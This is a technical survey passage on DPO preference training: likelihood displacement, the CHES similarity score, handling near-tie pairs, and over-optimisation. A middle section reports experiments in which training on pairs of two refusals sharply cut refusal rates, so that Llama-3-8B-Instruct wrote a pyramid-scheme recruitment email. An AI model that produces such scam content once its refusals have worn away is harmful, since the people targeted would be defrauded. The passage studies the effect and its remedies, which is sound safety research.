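When the two words had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. These are separate tokens with the same meaning, so the displacement was benign. When the two words had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words that meant the opposite of the preferred one. Displacement also occurred in models trained without the supervised round and in models trained with IPO, although some of those drops in probability were only a few percentage points.

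The table shows the largest fall between any two points in each run, not the change from start to finish, and the harmful part was often temporary. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average by step 5 and was among the three biggest gainers in all eight runs that the researchers kept. By step 25 it had dropped out of the top three, and a lower-case "no" had gained 90 points. In Gemma-2B, "No" was among the top gainers at step 5 in all ten runs, and a word for "yes" was among them in at most three. The claim that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raises the probability of "Yes" therefore rests mostly on OLMo-1B. Still, ordinary preference training passes over each pair only once or a few times, so the early steps may better reflect practice than the end of a 100-step run.

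### Why "Yes" can gain from a comparison of "No" and "Never"

To predict the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. The last layer has a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$ in the vocabulary, and it computes the token's logit as the inner product $W_z\cdot h$. A token becomes likely when its vector points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state.

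To widen the margin between a preferred token $w$ and a dispreferred token $l$, training moves the hidden state in the direction $W_w - W_l$. This changes the logit of every other token $z$ in proportion to

$$W_z\cdot(W_w - W_l).$$

Whatever the two words share cancels out, so the tokens that gain the most probability are those that resemble the difference between the words. That difference may have little in common with the preferred word.

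Suppose token vectors have two coordinates, and the first measures how negative a word is. Let "No" be $(3, 1)$, "Never" $(4, 0)$ and "Yes" $(-3, 1)$. "No" is slightly less negative than "Never", so subtracting "Never" from "No" gives $(-1, 1)$. Adding this difference to the hidden state changes the logit of "No" by $-2$, that of "Never" by $-4$ and that of "Yes" by $+4$. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows by 2, as the loss requires, but only the logit of "Yes" rises.

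To see whether real models look like this, Razin and colleagues split the difference vector into a part along the preferred word's own vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer for every pair they tested. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part along "No" had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part 3.14. In OLMo-1B, the lengths were 1.62 and 2.26. These results fit the explanation but don't complete it, because "Yes" gained probability more consistently in OLMo-1B, where the two lengths were closer. A long perpendicular part allows unrelated words to gain probability but doesn't determine which ones will.

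### A proof that single-token pairs behave well

Yuan and colleagues prove that a DPO step on a single-token pair raises the preferred token and lowers the dispreferred one, which seems to rule out the results above. The two findings are compatible because the proof freezes the hidden state and trains only the last layer. Razin and colleagues let both train. Their formula for the change in the preferred token's log-probability can be written as

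$$\Delta\log\pi_w \approx C\Big[(1-p_w+p_l)\,\|h\|^2 + (W_w-\bar W)\cdot(W_w-W_l)\Big],$$

where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the two tokens, $C$ is a positive step size, and $\bar W$ is the average of all token vectors, each weighted by its token's probability.

The term with $\|h\|^2$ comes from training the last layer. It is the change $C(1-p_w+p_l)$ from the "Canberra" and "Sydney" example, scaled by the size of the hidden state, and is never negative. The other term comes from moving the hidden state and can have either sign. With the toy vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes", it equals $2p_{\text{Never}} - 6p_{\text{Yes}}$, which is negative when "Yes" is more than a third as likely as "Never". If it is negative enough to outweigh the last-layer term, "No" loses probability.

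Freezing the hidden state removes that term, so displacement cannot occur. Razin and colleagues also prove this, without Yuan and colleagues' assumption that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of tokens. DPO normally trains the whole network, so the version with a trainable hidden state is closer to practice. In that version, displacement is possible but not inevitable. In the GPT-2 sentiment test, where the labels were the opposites "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred single-token label gained probability.

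The frozen case also weakens a rival explanation, Ren and Sutherland's "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely answer moves probability mainly to answers that are already likely. They analysed a linear model with a fixed hidden state. Razin and colleagues point out that the preferred token can never lose probability in such a model, because the upward push on it makes up for the squeeze. Squeezing may well contribute in real networks, but it cannot fully explain the lost probability.

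Like the gradient condition, the formula describes only a very small step. It also assumes that training can change each hidden state independently, whereas in a real network changing one changes the others.

### The CHES score

In a longer answer, the model computes a new hidden state before each token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which it predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred answer. The CHES score of the pair is

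$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed hidden states, minus the inner product of the preferred answer's sum with itself. A higher score means the pair is more similar and predicts more displacement.

The score has the same form as $g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_w\|^2$, which determines under gradient entanglement whether a DPO step lowers the preferred answer's probability. The forms match because the last layer's gradient is a sum, over the answer's tokens, of each token's hidden state multiplied by the model's prediction error there. The exact formula for displacement therefore gives each pair of token positions a coefficient between $-2$ and $2$ that depends on those errors. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and they simplified the formula by setting every coefficient to one. Computing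 the resulting score takes one pass of the model over the data and no gradients.

This simplification makes the score sensitive to length. Suppose every hidden state is the same vector of length 1. If the preferred answer has two tokens and the dispreferred answer has five, the score is $2\times5 - 2^2 = 6$. With the lengths swapped, it is $5\times2 - 5^2 = -15$. Real hidden states vary more, but they tend to point the same way. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated answers, over 99% of the inner products between different answers' hidden states were positive.

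As a result, high-scoring pairs often have a longer dispreferred answer. One of the highest-scoring pairs for Gemma-2B consists of two tutorials for a messy fishtail braid, the preferred one 268 tokens long and the other 564. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B consists of a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token answer with no recipe. To remove this bias, Razin and colleagues define a length-normalised score, which uses the average hidden state of each answer instead of the sum. In the example with identical hidden states, this score is zero whichever answer is longer.

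### Shared wording and shared representation

Before CHES, overlap in wording was the main suspected cause of the drop in the preferred answer's probability. Pal and colleagues had shown in controlled settings that training on pairs with a small *edit distance* (few changes turn one answer into the other) can lower that probability. Yuan and colleagues' theorem about answers that differ in one token also supports this explanation.

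Razin and colleagues compared the two measures on ordinary preference data. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score and took five groups of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a separate copy of the model on each group with DPO and recorded how the log-probability of that group's preferred answers changed. They repeated the procedure with pairs ranked by edit distance, and again by the inner product of the two answers' final hidden states.

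The CHES ranking matched the degree of displacement exactly. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance and the final hidden states were not useful predictors. In almost every group formed with them, the preferred answers became more likely, and the few falls were small. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm, a smaller dataset with human labels, and with IPO in place of DPO.

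Shared wording can cause harm. In Yuan and colleagues' sentiment test, where the two answers were otherwise almost the same, a long shared ending lowered the preferred answer's probability. But in ordinary datasets, different models often write the two answers, so few pairs are likely to be near-copies. A pair in these datasets can cause a lot of displacement even if its answers share few words, or none even if they share many. A developer who removes only near-duplicates will therefore probably miss most of the pairs that cause displacement.

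However, this test used the plain CHES score, which tends to be higher for pairs with a long dispreferred answer. Such answers also tend to have larger gradients, which is a separate reason for the preferred answer's probability to fall. Some of the score's success may therefore come from measuring length rather than similarity.

### Training a model to refuse

Safety training can easily produce pairs like "No" and "Never". Developers often improve a model by sampling two of its answers and labelling the better one. If the model already refuses most unsafe requests, many of these pairs will contain two refusals, and such pairs will become more common as the model refuses more often.

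Razin and colleagues tried this with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions and to refuse some harmful ones. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. The researchers dropped 15 of its 450 basic prompts because they lacked suitable human-labelled answers, and trained on 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was the preferred answer. Otherwise, a separate reward model chose the preferred answer. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

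One pass of DPO over these pairs made both models refuse much less often. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. One prompt asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's original answers were refusals, worded slightly differently, but after training it wrote the email.

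Safety training often involves a trade-off with helpfulness, but here the researchers made no attempt to keep the models helpful. Refusal rates dropped as they had on the full dataset even when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, so that every preferred answer was a refusal. The drop therefore did not require the pairs of two non-refusals in the full dataset, where the preferred answer complied with the unsafe request.

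Different pairs may also have interfered with one another. A stock phrase such as "I cannot help with that" can appear in the preferred answer of one pair and the rejected answer of another. Razin and colleagues show that pairs can interfere even without such a contradiction. In their setting with one-token answers, suppose one prompt should get "No", and training on a different prompt teaches the model to prefer "Yes" to "Maybe". If the model already gives "Yes" a higher probability than "Maybe" on the first prompt, this training will usually lower the probability of "No" there. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar spillover with full-length answers. Training on one pair also raised the probability of answers with related meanings, and with many pairs the updates interfered. The paper suggests this interference as a possible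 source of displacement.

The drop in refusals might have been smaller with a lower learning rate. Razin and colleagues used the largest of five learning rates at which training remained stable, and it was 50 times the rate in their one-token DPO experiments.

### Three remedies

Razin and colleagues tried three ways to preserve refusals. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The second was to keep all the pairs and add a supervised term to the loss, as CPO does. The third was to replace the models' own answers with "gold" pairs, each a refusal and a non-refusal written by various other models and labelled by human raters. The table gives the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability during training.

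| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Falls sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Does not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Does not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rises by more than with the supervised term |

Filtering gave higher refusal rates than the supervised term did at the best of the three weights tried. The preferred answers still lost a great deal of probability in the filtered runs, whereas the supervised term made them more likely. The probability lost in the filtered runs must have gone largely to other refusals, which makes the displacement benign. A developer who watched only the preferred answers' log-probabilities would have wrongly chosen the supervised term.

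The filter worked by removing pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, which tended to have high scores. Pairs with one of each had low scores. In these mixed pairs, the answers differ in whether they refuse, so widening the margin pushes the model in the intended direction. A developer could also have found the mixed pairs from the judge's labels, so for refusals they might do about as well without CHES. The score would be more useful where no such label exists.

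The filtered set also held only about 18 pairs (5% of about 370), fewer than the 32 in a normal training batch, so these models received much less training than the others. That cannot explain why their refusal rates rose, but it makes the comparison with the supervised term less reliable. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

The gold pairs support the same conclusion about contrast, because each one pairs a refusal with a non-refusal. The comparison is not exact, since the researchers trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate. Gold pairs also require human labels and answers from other models, whereas the filter needs only data a developer already has.

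### When losing probability does no harm

Displacement is common outside safety training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO lowers the likelihood of both preferred and dispreferred answers, on test data as well as on the training pairs. Displacement is not usually catastrophic, since developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following. Razin and colleagues suggest that it is often benign in that setting.

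A request for a holiday itinerary has thousands of good answers. If a model becomes less likely to produce the itinerary in the dataset, it will probably produce another reasonable one. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so almost any probability that a correct answer loses goes to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why earlier researchers found that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. Refusals fall in between. There are many acceptable ways to refuse, but the models in the experiment still moved to compliance.

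A moderate drop in the likelihood of the preferred answers can even accompany better output. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, and used a reward model to compare their answers with those of other models. Making the preferred answers more likely did not consistently improve the models' output and sometimes made it worse. Higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, but slightly lower likelihood was associated with more varied answers and better performance on new prompts.

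Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the preferred answers had lost too much probability. At each step they measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the ten most likely next tokens. At first the spread became more even as the preferred answers lost probability, which meant that their tokens were still more likely than the others, but by less. When the spread began to narrow again, other tokens had become more likely, and quality tended to fall. The second sign was a drop in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, which makes the output more random. Both measures track where the lost probability goes, which can't be determined from the preferred answer's likelihood alone.

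*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) goes further and treats displacement as part of learning a complex preference. The preferred answers in a typical dataset are often already very likely under the reference model. If people value many styles and aims at once, a model that learns their preferences has to spread its probability more widely, taking some from its most likely answers. The paper offers this as a hypothesis about tasks such as general instruction following. It could explain why good models show displacement, but a flatter distribution can give more probability to bad answers as easily as to good ones. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a model would move from refusing to complying.

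### Does filtering help outside refusals?

The refusal result comes from two models of at most 8 billion parameters, both released in 2024, and a few hundred prompts, all unsafe. A real training set would mix unsafe requests with ordinary ones and contain far more pairs whose answers clearly differ. Razin and colleagues do not claim that catastrophic displacement happens in every setting, and they leave open whether CHES filtering would help with general instruction following.

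Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested that question and got a negative answer. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 3.73% |
| DPO | 9.37% |
| DPO, keeping 90% of pairs by CHES score | 8.13% |
| DPO, keeping 50% of pairs by CHES score | 6.16% |
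| DPOP, which penalises falls in the preferred answer's probability | 4.53% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 4.25% |

Every remedy for displacement did worse than plain DPO, and stricter filtering did worse than mild filtering. The plain DPO score comes from a model that other researchers trained and released, so differences in tuning may account for some of the gap. Even so, the results are what we would expect if displacement on UltraFeedback is mostly benign. In that case, filtering discards useful comparisons to prevent a harm that hardly occurs, and pushing up the preferred answers ties the model to texts that there is no special reason to reproduce. Computing CHES scores for filtering 60,000 pairs also took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes of training.

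CHES filtering beat the supervised term in both filtering experiments. The results differed on whether either method was better than doing nothing, most likely because the data differed. The alternative to a refusal was often compliance on the refusal prompts, while the alternative to a good answer on UltraFeedback was usually another good answer.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still cites Razin and colleagues' experiment as the evidence for filtering out similar pairs with CHES. But it argues that a pair unsuitable for a margin objective may contain information that a different training method could use.

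A filter for similar representations will not necessarily catch pairs of similar quality. Pang and colleagues compared the two kinds of closeness on UltraFeedback, using a separate text-embedding model. Pairs with nearly equal ratings tended to be further apart in the embedding than pairs with a clear winner, an odd result that they suspect is due to limitations of the embedding model.

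## Pairs of nearly equal quality

Two answers can be close in quality without being close in wording or representation. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to relieve work stress. One answer recommends hiking and cycling at weekends and has a reward of 0.9, while the other recommends stretching during breaks and has a reward of 0.8. The answers share few words but are similar in quality.

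Two responses can also differ greatly in quality but hardly at all in wording. For example, two proofs that $a^2+b^2\ge 2ab$ might both start from $(a-b)^2\ge 0$ and match word for word, except that one expands the square as $a^2-2ab+b^2$ and the other as $a^2+2ab+b^2$. The wrong sign makes the second proof invalid. This section is mainly about pairs like the stress answers, which we call near-ties.

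### What one label leaves out

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the better answer 52.5% of the time when the quality gap is 0.1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. If raters label 1,000 pairs once each, they will pick the worse answer about 475 times at a gap of 0.1 and about 120 times at a gap of 2. Label noise is therefore worst in near-ties, which are common. Pang and colleagues found that the ratings of the two answers differ by less than one point in about half the pairs in UltraFeedback.

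A binary label treats both cases as certain. To see what this does to DPO, suppose that many raters label the same pair and a share $p$ of them prefer the first answer. The average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m),$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of the first answer. The slope of this loss is $\sigma(m)-p$, so training stops pushing when $\sigma(m)=p$. For $p=52.5\%$ that happens at a margin of 0.1, which is exactly the quality gap.

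When a pair has only one label, $p$ is 1, and no finite margin brings the slope to zero. DPO therefore keeps widening the margin of a near-tie as it does for a clear win, even if the rater picked the worse answer. Training on many similar pairs partly averages out their labels, but repeated passes over the same data let the model fit each label separately.

IPO avoids unbounded margins because its squared loss has a fixed target of 1, but every pair with one label gets that same target. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) points out that a uniform target strengthens the signal from near-ties and weakens the signal from clear wins. IPO would do better with many labels per pair, because its best margin would then be $2p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that the better response is preferred. That margin is 0.05 for a quality gap of 0.1 and 0.76 for a gap of 2. But most preference datasets have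 only one label per pair.

### Matching the target to the gap

If a dataset includes ratings, developers can use them to assign each preference a probability instead of treating the label as certain. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) takes the difference $d$ between the two answers' ratings, converts it into a target preference $p=\sigma(kd)$, and trains on the average loss above with that $p$. The margin then has a finite target, $kd$, which is larger for pairs with a larger rating gap.

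The constant $k$ converts rating points into Bradley–Terry rewards. Sun and colleagues also give an example where one answer is clearly better. Advice to talk to friends has a reward of 0.8, and advice to get drunk has 0.1. With $k=1$, the target preference for the good advice is only 67%, which seems too low. With $k=5$, it is 97%, while the target for the hiking and stretching answers is 62%. Kim and colleagues chose $k$ by accuracy on validation data.

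The researchers trained Gemma models on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the answers, and on SHP, a set of Reddit replies with users' votes. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

| Gemma 7B | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| MMPO | 7.53 | 7.23 |

The methods differ little on UltraFeedback, but on SHP, DPO made the model worse and MMPO made it better. Kim and colleagues suggest that human preferences are noisier, which would make it more important to account for the gap in quality between replies. Votes are a rough measure of quality, since they also depend on how many people saw a reply, but using them still seems to have helped.

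MMPO also raised the 7B model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a model ranks pairs correctly, from 73.0% to 75.6%. But it lowered accuracy on the safety pairs from 73.7% to 71.1%. IPO reached only 6.50 on MT-Bench after training on UltraFeedback, so a finite target does not guarantee a better model.

### Changing the push on each pair

Other methods keep the hard label and change how strongly each pair affects training. γ-PO, by Sun and colleagues, builds on SimPO, which subtracts the same offset $\gamma$ from every pair's margin $m$. Training pushes the margin up with strength $\sigma(\gamma-m)$, which increases with the offset. At each step, γ-PO computes the model's current margin on every pair in the batch, lowers the offset for pairs with narrow margins and raises it for pairs with wide ones. A penalty keeps the offsets close together.

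The reasoning is that a narrow margin often indicates an unreliable label. But the adjustment can be tiny. For Mistral-7B, the offsets ranged only from about 0.23 to 0.28. At a margin of zero, going from the lowest offset to the highest changes the push from 0.557 to 0.570, or by about 2%. In γ-PO, as in SimPO, pairs with narrow margins still get a stronger push than pairs with wide ones, but the push on narrow pairs is weaker than it is in SimPO.

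On AlpacaEval 2, γ-PO raised SimPO's length-adjusted win rate from 54.3% to 55.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 29.3% to 31.2% for Mistral, from 70.9% to 72.0% for Gemma-2-9B and from 33.3% to 39.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 or 1.5 points, so only the Qwen gain clearly exceeds the noise.

Sun and colleagues also flipped 10% or 20% of the labels at random. With these flipped labels, γ-PO's average score over two benchmarks was about 1.5 points higher than SimPO's. This test does not reproduce the noise in near-ties, because random flips affect clear wins as often as near-ties.

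*AMaPO* uses the same quantity, the margin of the model being trained, but adjusts the offset in the opposite direction. Pairs whose margin is above the batch average get no offset. For the others, the offset grows exponentially as the margin falls further below the average. At the setting that worked best for Llama-3-8B, every pair below the average gets an offset of at least 3. The aim is to correct the pairs the model ranks wrongly rather than keep training on those it already ranks correctly.

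This also beat SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, by 1.4 to 4.4 points across four models. But the full method was not consistently better than simpler versions. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, also giving an offset to the above-average pairs raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, although the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. On the base model, the same change lowered the win rate from 26.3% to 22.3%.

A narrow margin is ambiguous for both methods, because it may belong to a near-tie or to a clear win that the model has not learned yet. At the start of DPO training, every pair has a margin of zero, including the pair about talking to friends and getting drunk. It makes sense to weaken the push for near-ties and strengthen it for clear wins that the model still gets wrong.

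Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, propose dropping many of the pairs whose margins stay narrow after a trial round of training. But their printed formula gives the narrowest pairs the highest chance of staying in the data, so it is unclear whether the filter is meant to favor pairs with wide or narrow margins.

### Amplifying near-ties with a reward model

Rho's method, MADPO, avoids this ambiguity by measuring the gap with a separate reward model, which it first trains on the same pairs. It then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

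$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)},$$

where $h$ is the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser. The factor $c$ is above 1 when the gap is narrow and below 1 when it is wide. If the reward model strongly disagrees with the label, the weight is simply 1, which prevents a few mislabelled pairs from dominating training.

The effect of this weighting depends on whether the reward model ranks the two responses the same way as the label, although Rho describes it as amplifying hard pairs. With $c=4$, the weight is 1.42 at $h=0.5$ and 0.32 at $h=-0.5$. For near-ties, it is 1.14 at $h=0.1$ and 0.84 at $h=-0.1$. MADPO therefore amplifies pairs where the two rankings match and discounts many of the others, which is a way of filtering noise.

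Rho proves that for narrow gaps the best margin is $c$ times the reward model's gap. The proof averages over labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. But with one fixed label per pair, the loss is DPO's loss times a constant, and the margin can still grow without limit.

MADPO and MMPO conflict most directly, since both start from an estimate of the quality gap. For pairs with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of zero, DPO pushes each margin with a strength of 0.5 in the direction of the label, but 47.5% of the labels are wrong, so the average push towards the better answer is only 0.025. MMPO with $k=1$ applies a push of 0.025 to every pair if the ratings are right. This removes the noise without changing the average, and the model learns how weak the preference is. MADPO with $c=4$ raises the average to about 0.1, which trains the model to exaggerate the preference.

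Rho tested MADPO on the TL;DR summaries with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The measure was the share of comparisons won minus the share lost. MADPO beat DPO by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on how randomly the models sampled their summaries. It beat β-DPO, which adjusts $\beta$ for a whole batch at a time, by 2 to 11 points.

Against the untrained model, a version that only amplified narrow gaps won by 80 to 83 points, compared with 42 to 45 for DPO. A version that only weakened wide gaps won by 48 to 52. These are the largest gains of any per-pair method, but they come from one model and one task. The experiment also does not separate the benefit of stronger pushes from the benefit of giving less weight to labels that conflict with the reward model's scores.

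### Selecting pairs by gap and distance

Developers can also choose better pairs before training begins. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, argue that a good pair differs a lot in quality and little in anything else, such as tone or format. Their score is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r)-0.5}{e+q+1},$$

where $r$ is the gap according to a reward model, $e$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $q$ is the difference between the answers' log-probabilities under the reference model.

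The two examples at the start of this section get very different scores. The proofs score 0.063 if they have a gap of 2, one edit between them and a log-probability difference of 4. The stress answers score 0.001 if they have a gap of 0.1, 20 edits between them and a log-probability difference of 5. CHES filtering would tend to remove the proofs, because the model probably represents them almost identically.

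Huang and Goyal trained three small models on datasets with different average DCRM. The correlation between a dataset's DCRM and the gain in AlpacaEval win rate was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. They also used DCRM to choose pairs from answers they had sampled. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, this raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% when the model wrote the answers itself, and from 20.0% to 24.5% when two other models wrote them.

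For LLaMA-2-7B, the same selection made almost no difference, with win rates of 22.36% before and 22.41% after. Removing the edit distance from the score raised the win rate to 24.04%. Removing the reward gap, so that pairs were chosen for similar wording but not for their difference in quality, cut it to 14.81%. These results support selecting pairs by their quality gap more strongly than selecting them for small edit distances.

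One of their comparisons shows the effect of changing only the labels. Each pair had one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. When a reward model chose the winner, it chose Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, and training raised LLaMA-3.2-1B's win rate from 14.2% to 20.0%. When the researchers always labelled Gemma's answer as the winner, which changed about 30% of the labels, the win rate fell to 10.3%. The model trained on these labels also developed stylistic habits, such as using more emojis.

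### Using near-ties for supervised training

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback's preference pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. The wider the rating gap in the training pairs, the better the model did on AlpacaEval 2.

They also trained on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, so the ratings gave no basis for choosing a winner. Llama's length-adjusted win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both answers were good and to 2.9% when both were bad. Mistral's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% when both were good and to 3.3% when both were bad. Training on ties did not reliably harm the models, but the models learned little from it.

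Their method, MixDPO, uses near-ties in another way. It first runs DPO on the pairs with clear gaps, starting with the widest. It then trains the model to imitate the preferred answers from the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5, without comparing them to the rejected answers. This makes sense because when both answers are good, the preferred one is worth imitating even if the label is nearly random.

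On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate was 14.4% with MixDPO and 9.4% with DPO. The supervised stage did better on this measure than discarding the near-ties. Pang and colleagues say that this stage counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overlong answers, so the gain may come partly from shorter answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, MixDPO did worse than DPO (16.6% against 20.4%).

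The result also depends heavily on which pairs go into the supervised stage:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% |
| MixDPO, imitation for gaps below 0.5 | 14.4% |
| MixDPO, imitation for gaps below 1 | 6.5% |
| MixDPO, imitation for gaps below 1.5 | 3.8% |
| MixDPO, closest tenth swapped with the next-closest tenth | 8.7% |
| Imitation of all preferred answers, no DPO | 0.3% |

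Imitating the preferred answers is harmful if it replaces too much of the comparison training. The whole gain also disappeared when the closest tenth of the pairs went back into DPO and the next-closest tenth was used for imitation instead. This result is harder to explain. The very closest pairs could be unusually harmful in DPO, or the gain could be fragile. These experiments support keeping near-ties out of a margin objective more strongly than they support any particular use of those pairs.

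### Comparing the treatments

The methods define closeness differently, and the researchers used different judges.

| Method | What counts as a close pair | Treatment | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMPO | Similar ratings or votes | Target preference near 50% | GPT-4 |
| γ-PO | Narrow margin in the model being trained | Slightly weaker push than in SimPO | GPT-4 Turbo |
| AMaPO | Narrow or negative margin in the model being trained | Much stronger push | GPT-4 Turbo |
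| MADPO | Similar scores from a reward model | Stronger push if the reward model agrees with the label | Gemini 3 Flash |
| DCRM | Similar scores from a reward model | Low priority in selection | GPT-4o mini |
| MixDPO | Similar ratings | Imitation of the preferred answer | GPT-4.1 |

γ-PO and AMaPO come closest to a direct test of opposite treatments. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, γ-PO gained 1.1 points over SimPO and AMaPO gained 1.4, both about as large as the standard error in Sun and colleagues' results. For this model, both groups sampled five answers to each prompt and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. That step removes many near-ties before training starts, so neither result tells us much about how to treat them.

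A different evaluation can reverse the order of two methods. *AMaPO* reports win rates for Llama-3-8B of 22.0% with SimPO and 18.2% with DPO. Pang and colleagues generated new answers with models that SimPO's developers had released, judged them with GPT-4.1, and got 6.8% for SimPO and 9.4% for DPO. Most of the gains from adjusting individual pairs are smaller than this shift, so they are weak evidence for one adjustment over another. Huang and Goyal kept the model and judge the same, and the sharp drop they found when they ignored the quality gap is larger than such differences. Developers therefore have better reason to check that their pairs differ in quality than to adopt a particular loss for near-ties.

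## Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and its relatives never query a reward model during training, so there is no outside score for the language model to exploit. The implicit reward can still play the part of the proxy. Averaged over the answers that the trained model itself writes, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

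For a fixed $\beta$, a model that drifts further from its reference always gives its own answers a higher implicit reward, whether or not they have improved. Over-optimisation here is drift that continues after true quality stops rising. Even an answer that isn't in any preference pair can gain implicit reward just by becoming more likely.

### How quality changes as the model drifts

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$, and made one pass through the data. As a substitute for the true reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

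With all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. A small $\beta$ lets the model drift further, and most runs with a small $\beta$ peaked within the first quarter of the pass, then got worse while the KL divergence kept growing. By then the model had trained on each comparison at most once, so repeated passes cannot explain the decline. The trends were similar with Gemma-2-2B and with Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

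IPO drifted less than DPO and SLiC at the same $\beta$ and was less prone to over-optimisation, as its fixed target margin would suggest. Larger models were also less prone to it. The 1B model reached much higher KL divergences and its performance declined almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward models also fits these curves, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fits about as well, so the result is only weak evidence that the two kinds of over-optimisation have the same cause.

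### Larger models and longer training

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in newer models. They trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and compared each with its starting version on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. The peak came later than in the Pythia runs, but those runs used different data, and Barla and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices rather than all the weights.

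*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* compares three losses on TL;DR, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and reports how far quality can fall. The table gives win rates against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

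χPO adds a stronger penalty on drift to DPO's KL penalty. SquaredPO, the paper's own method, multiplies the implicit reward by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$. This factor grows as an answer becomes less likely, so a much smaller fall in the dispreferred answer's probability is enough to satisfy the loss. Among the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, only 4.21% kept falling in every later pass, compared with nearly all of them under DPO.

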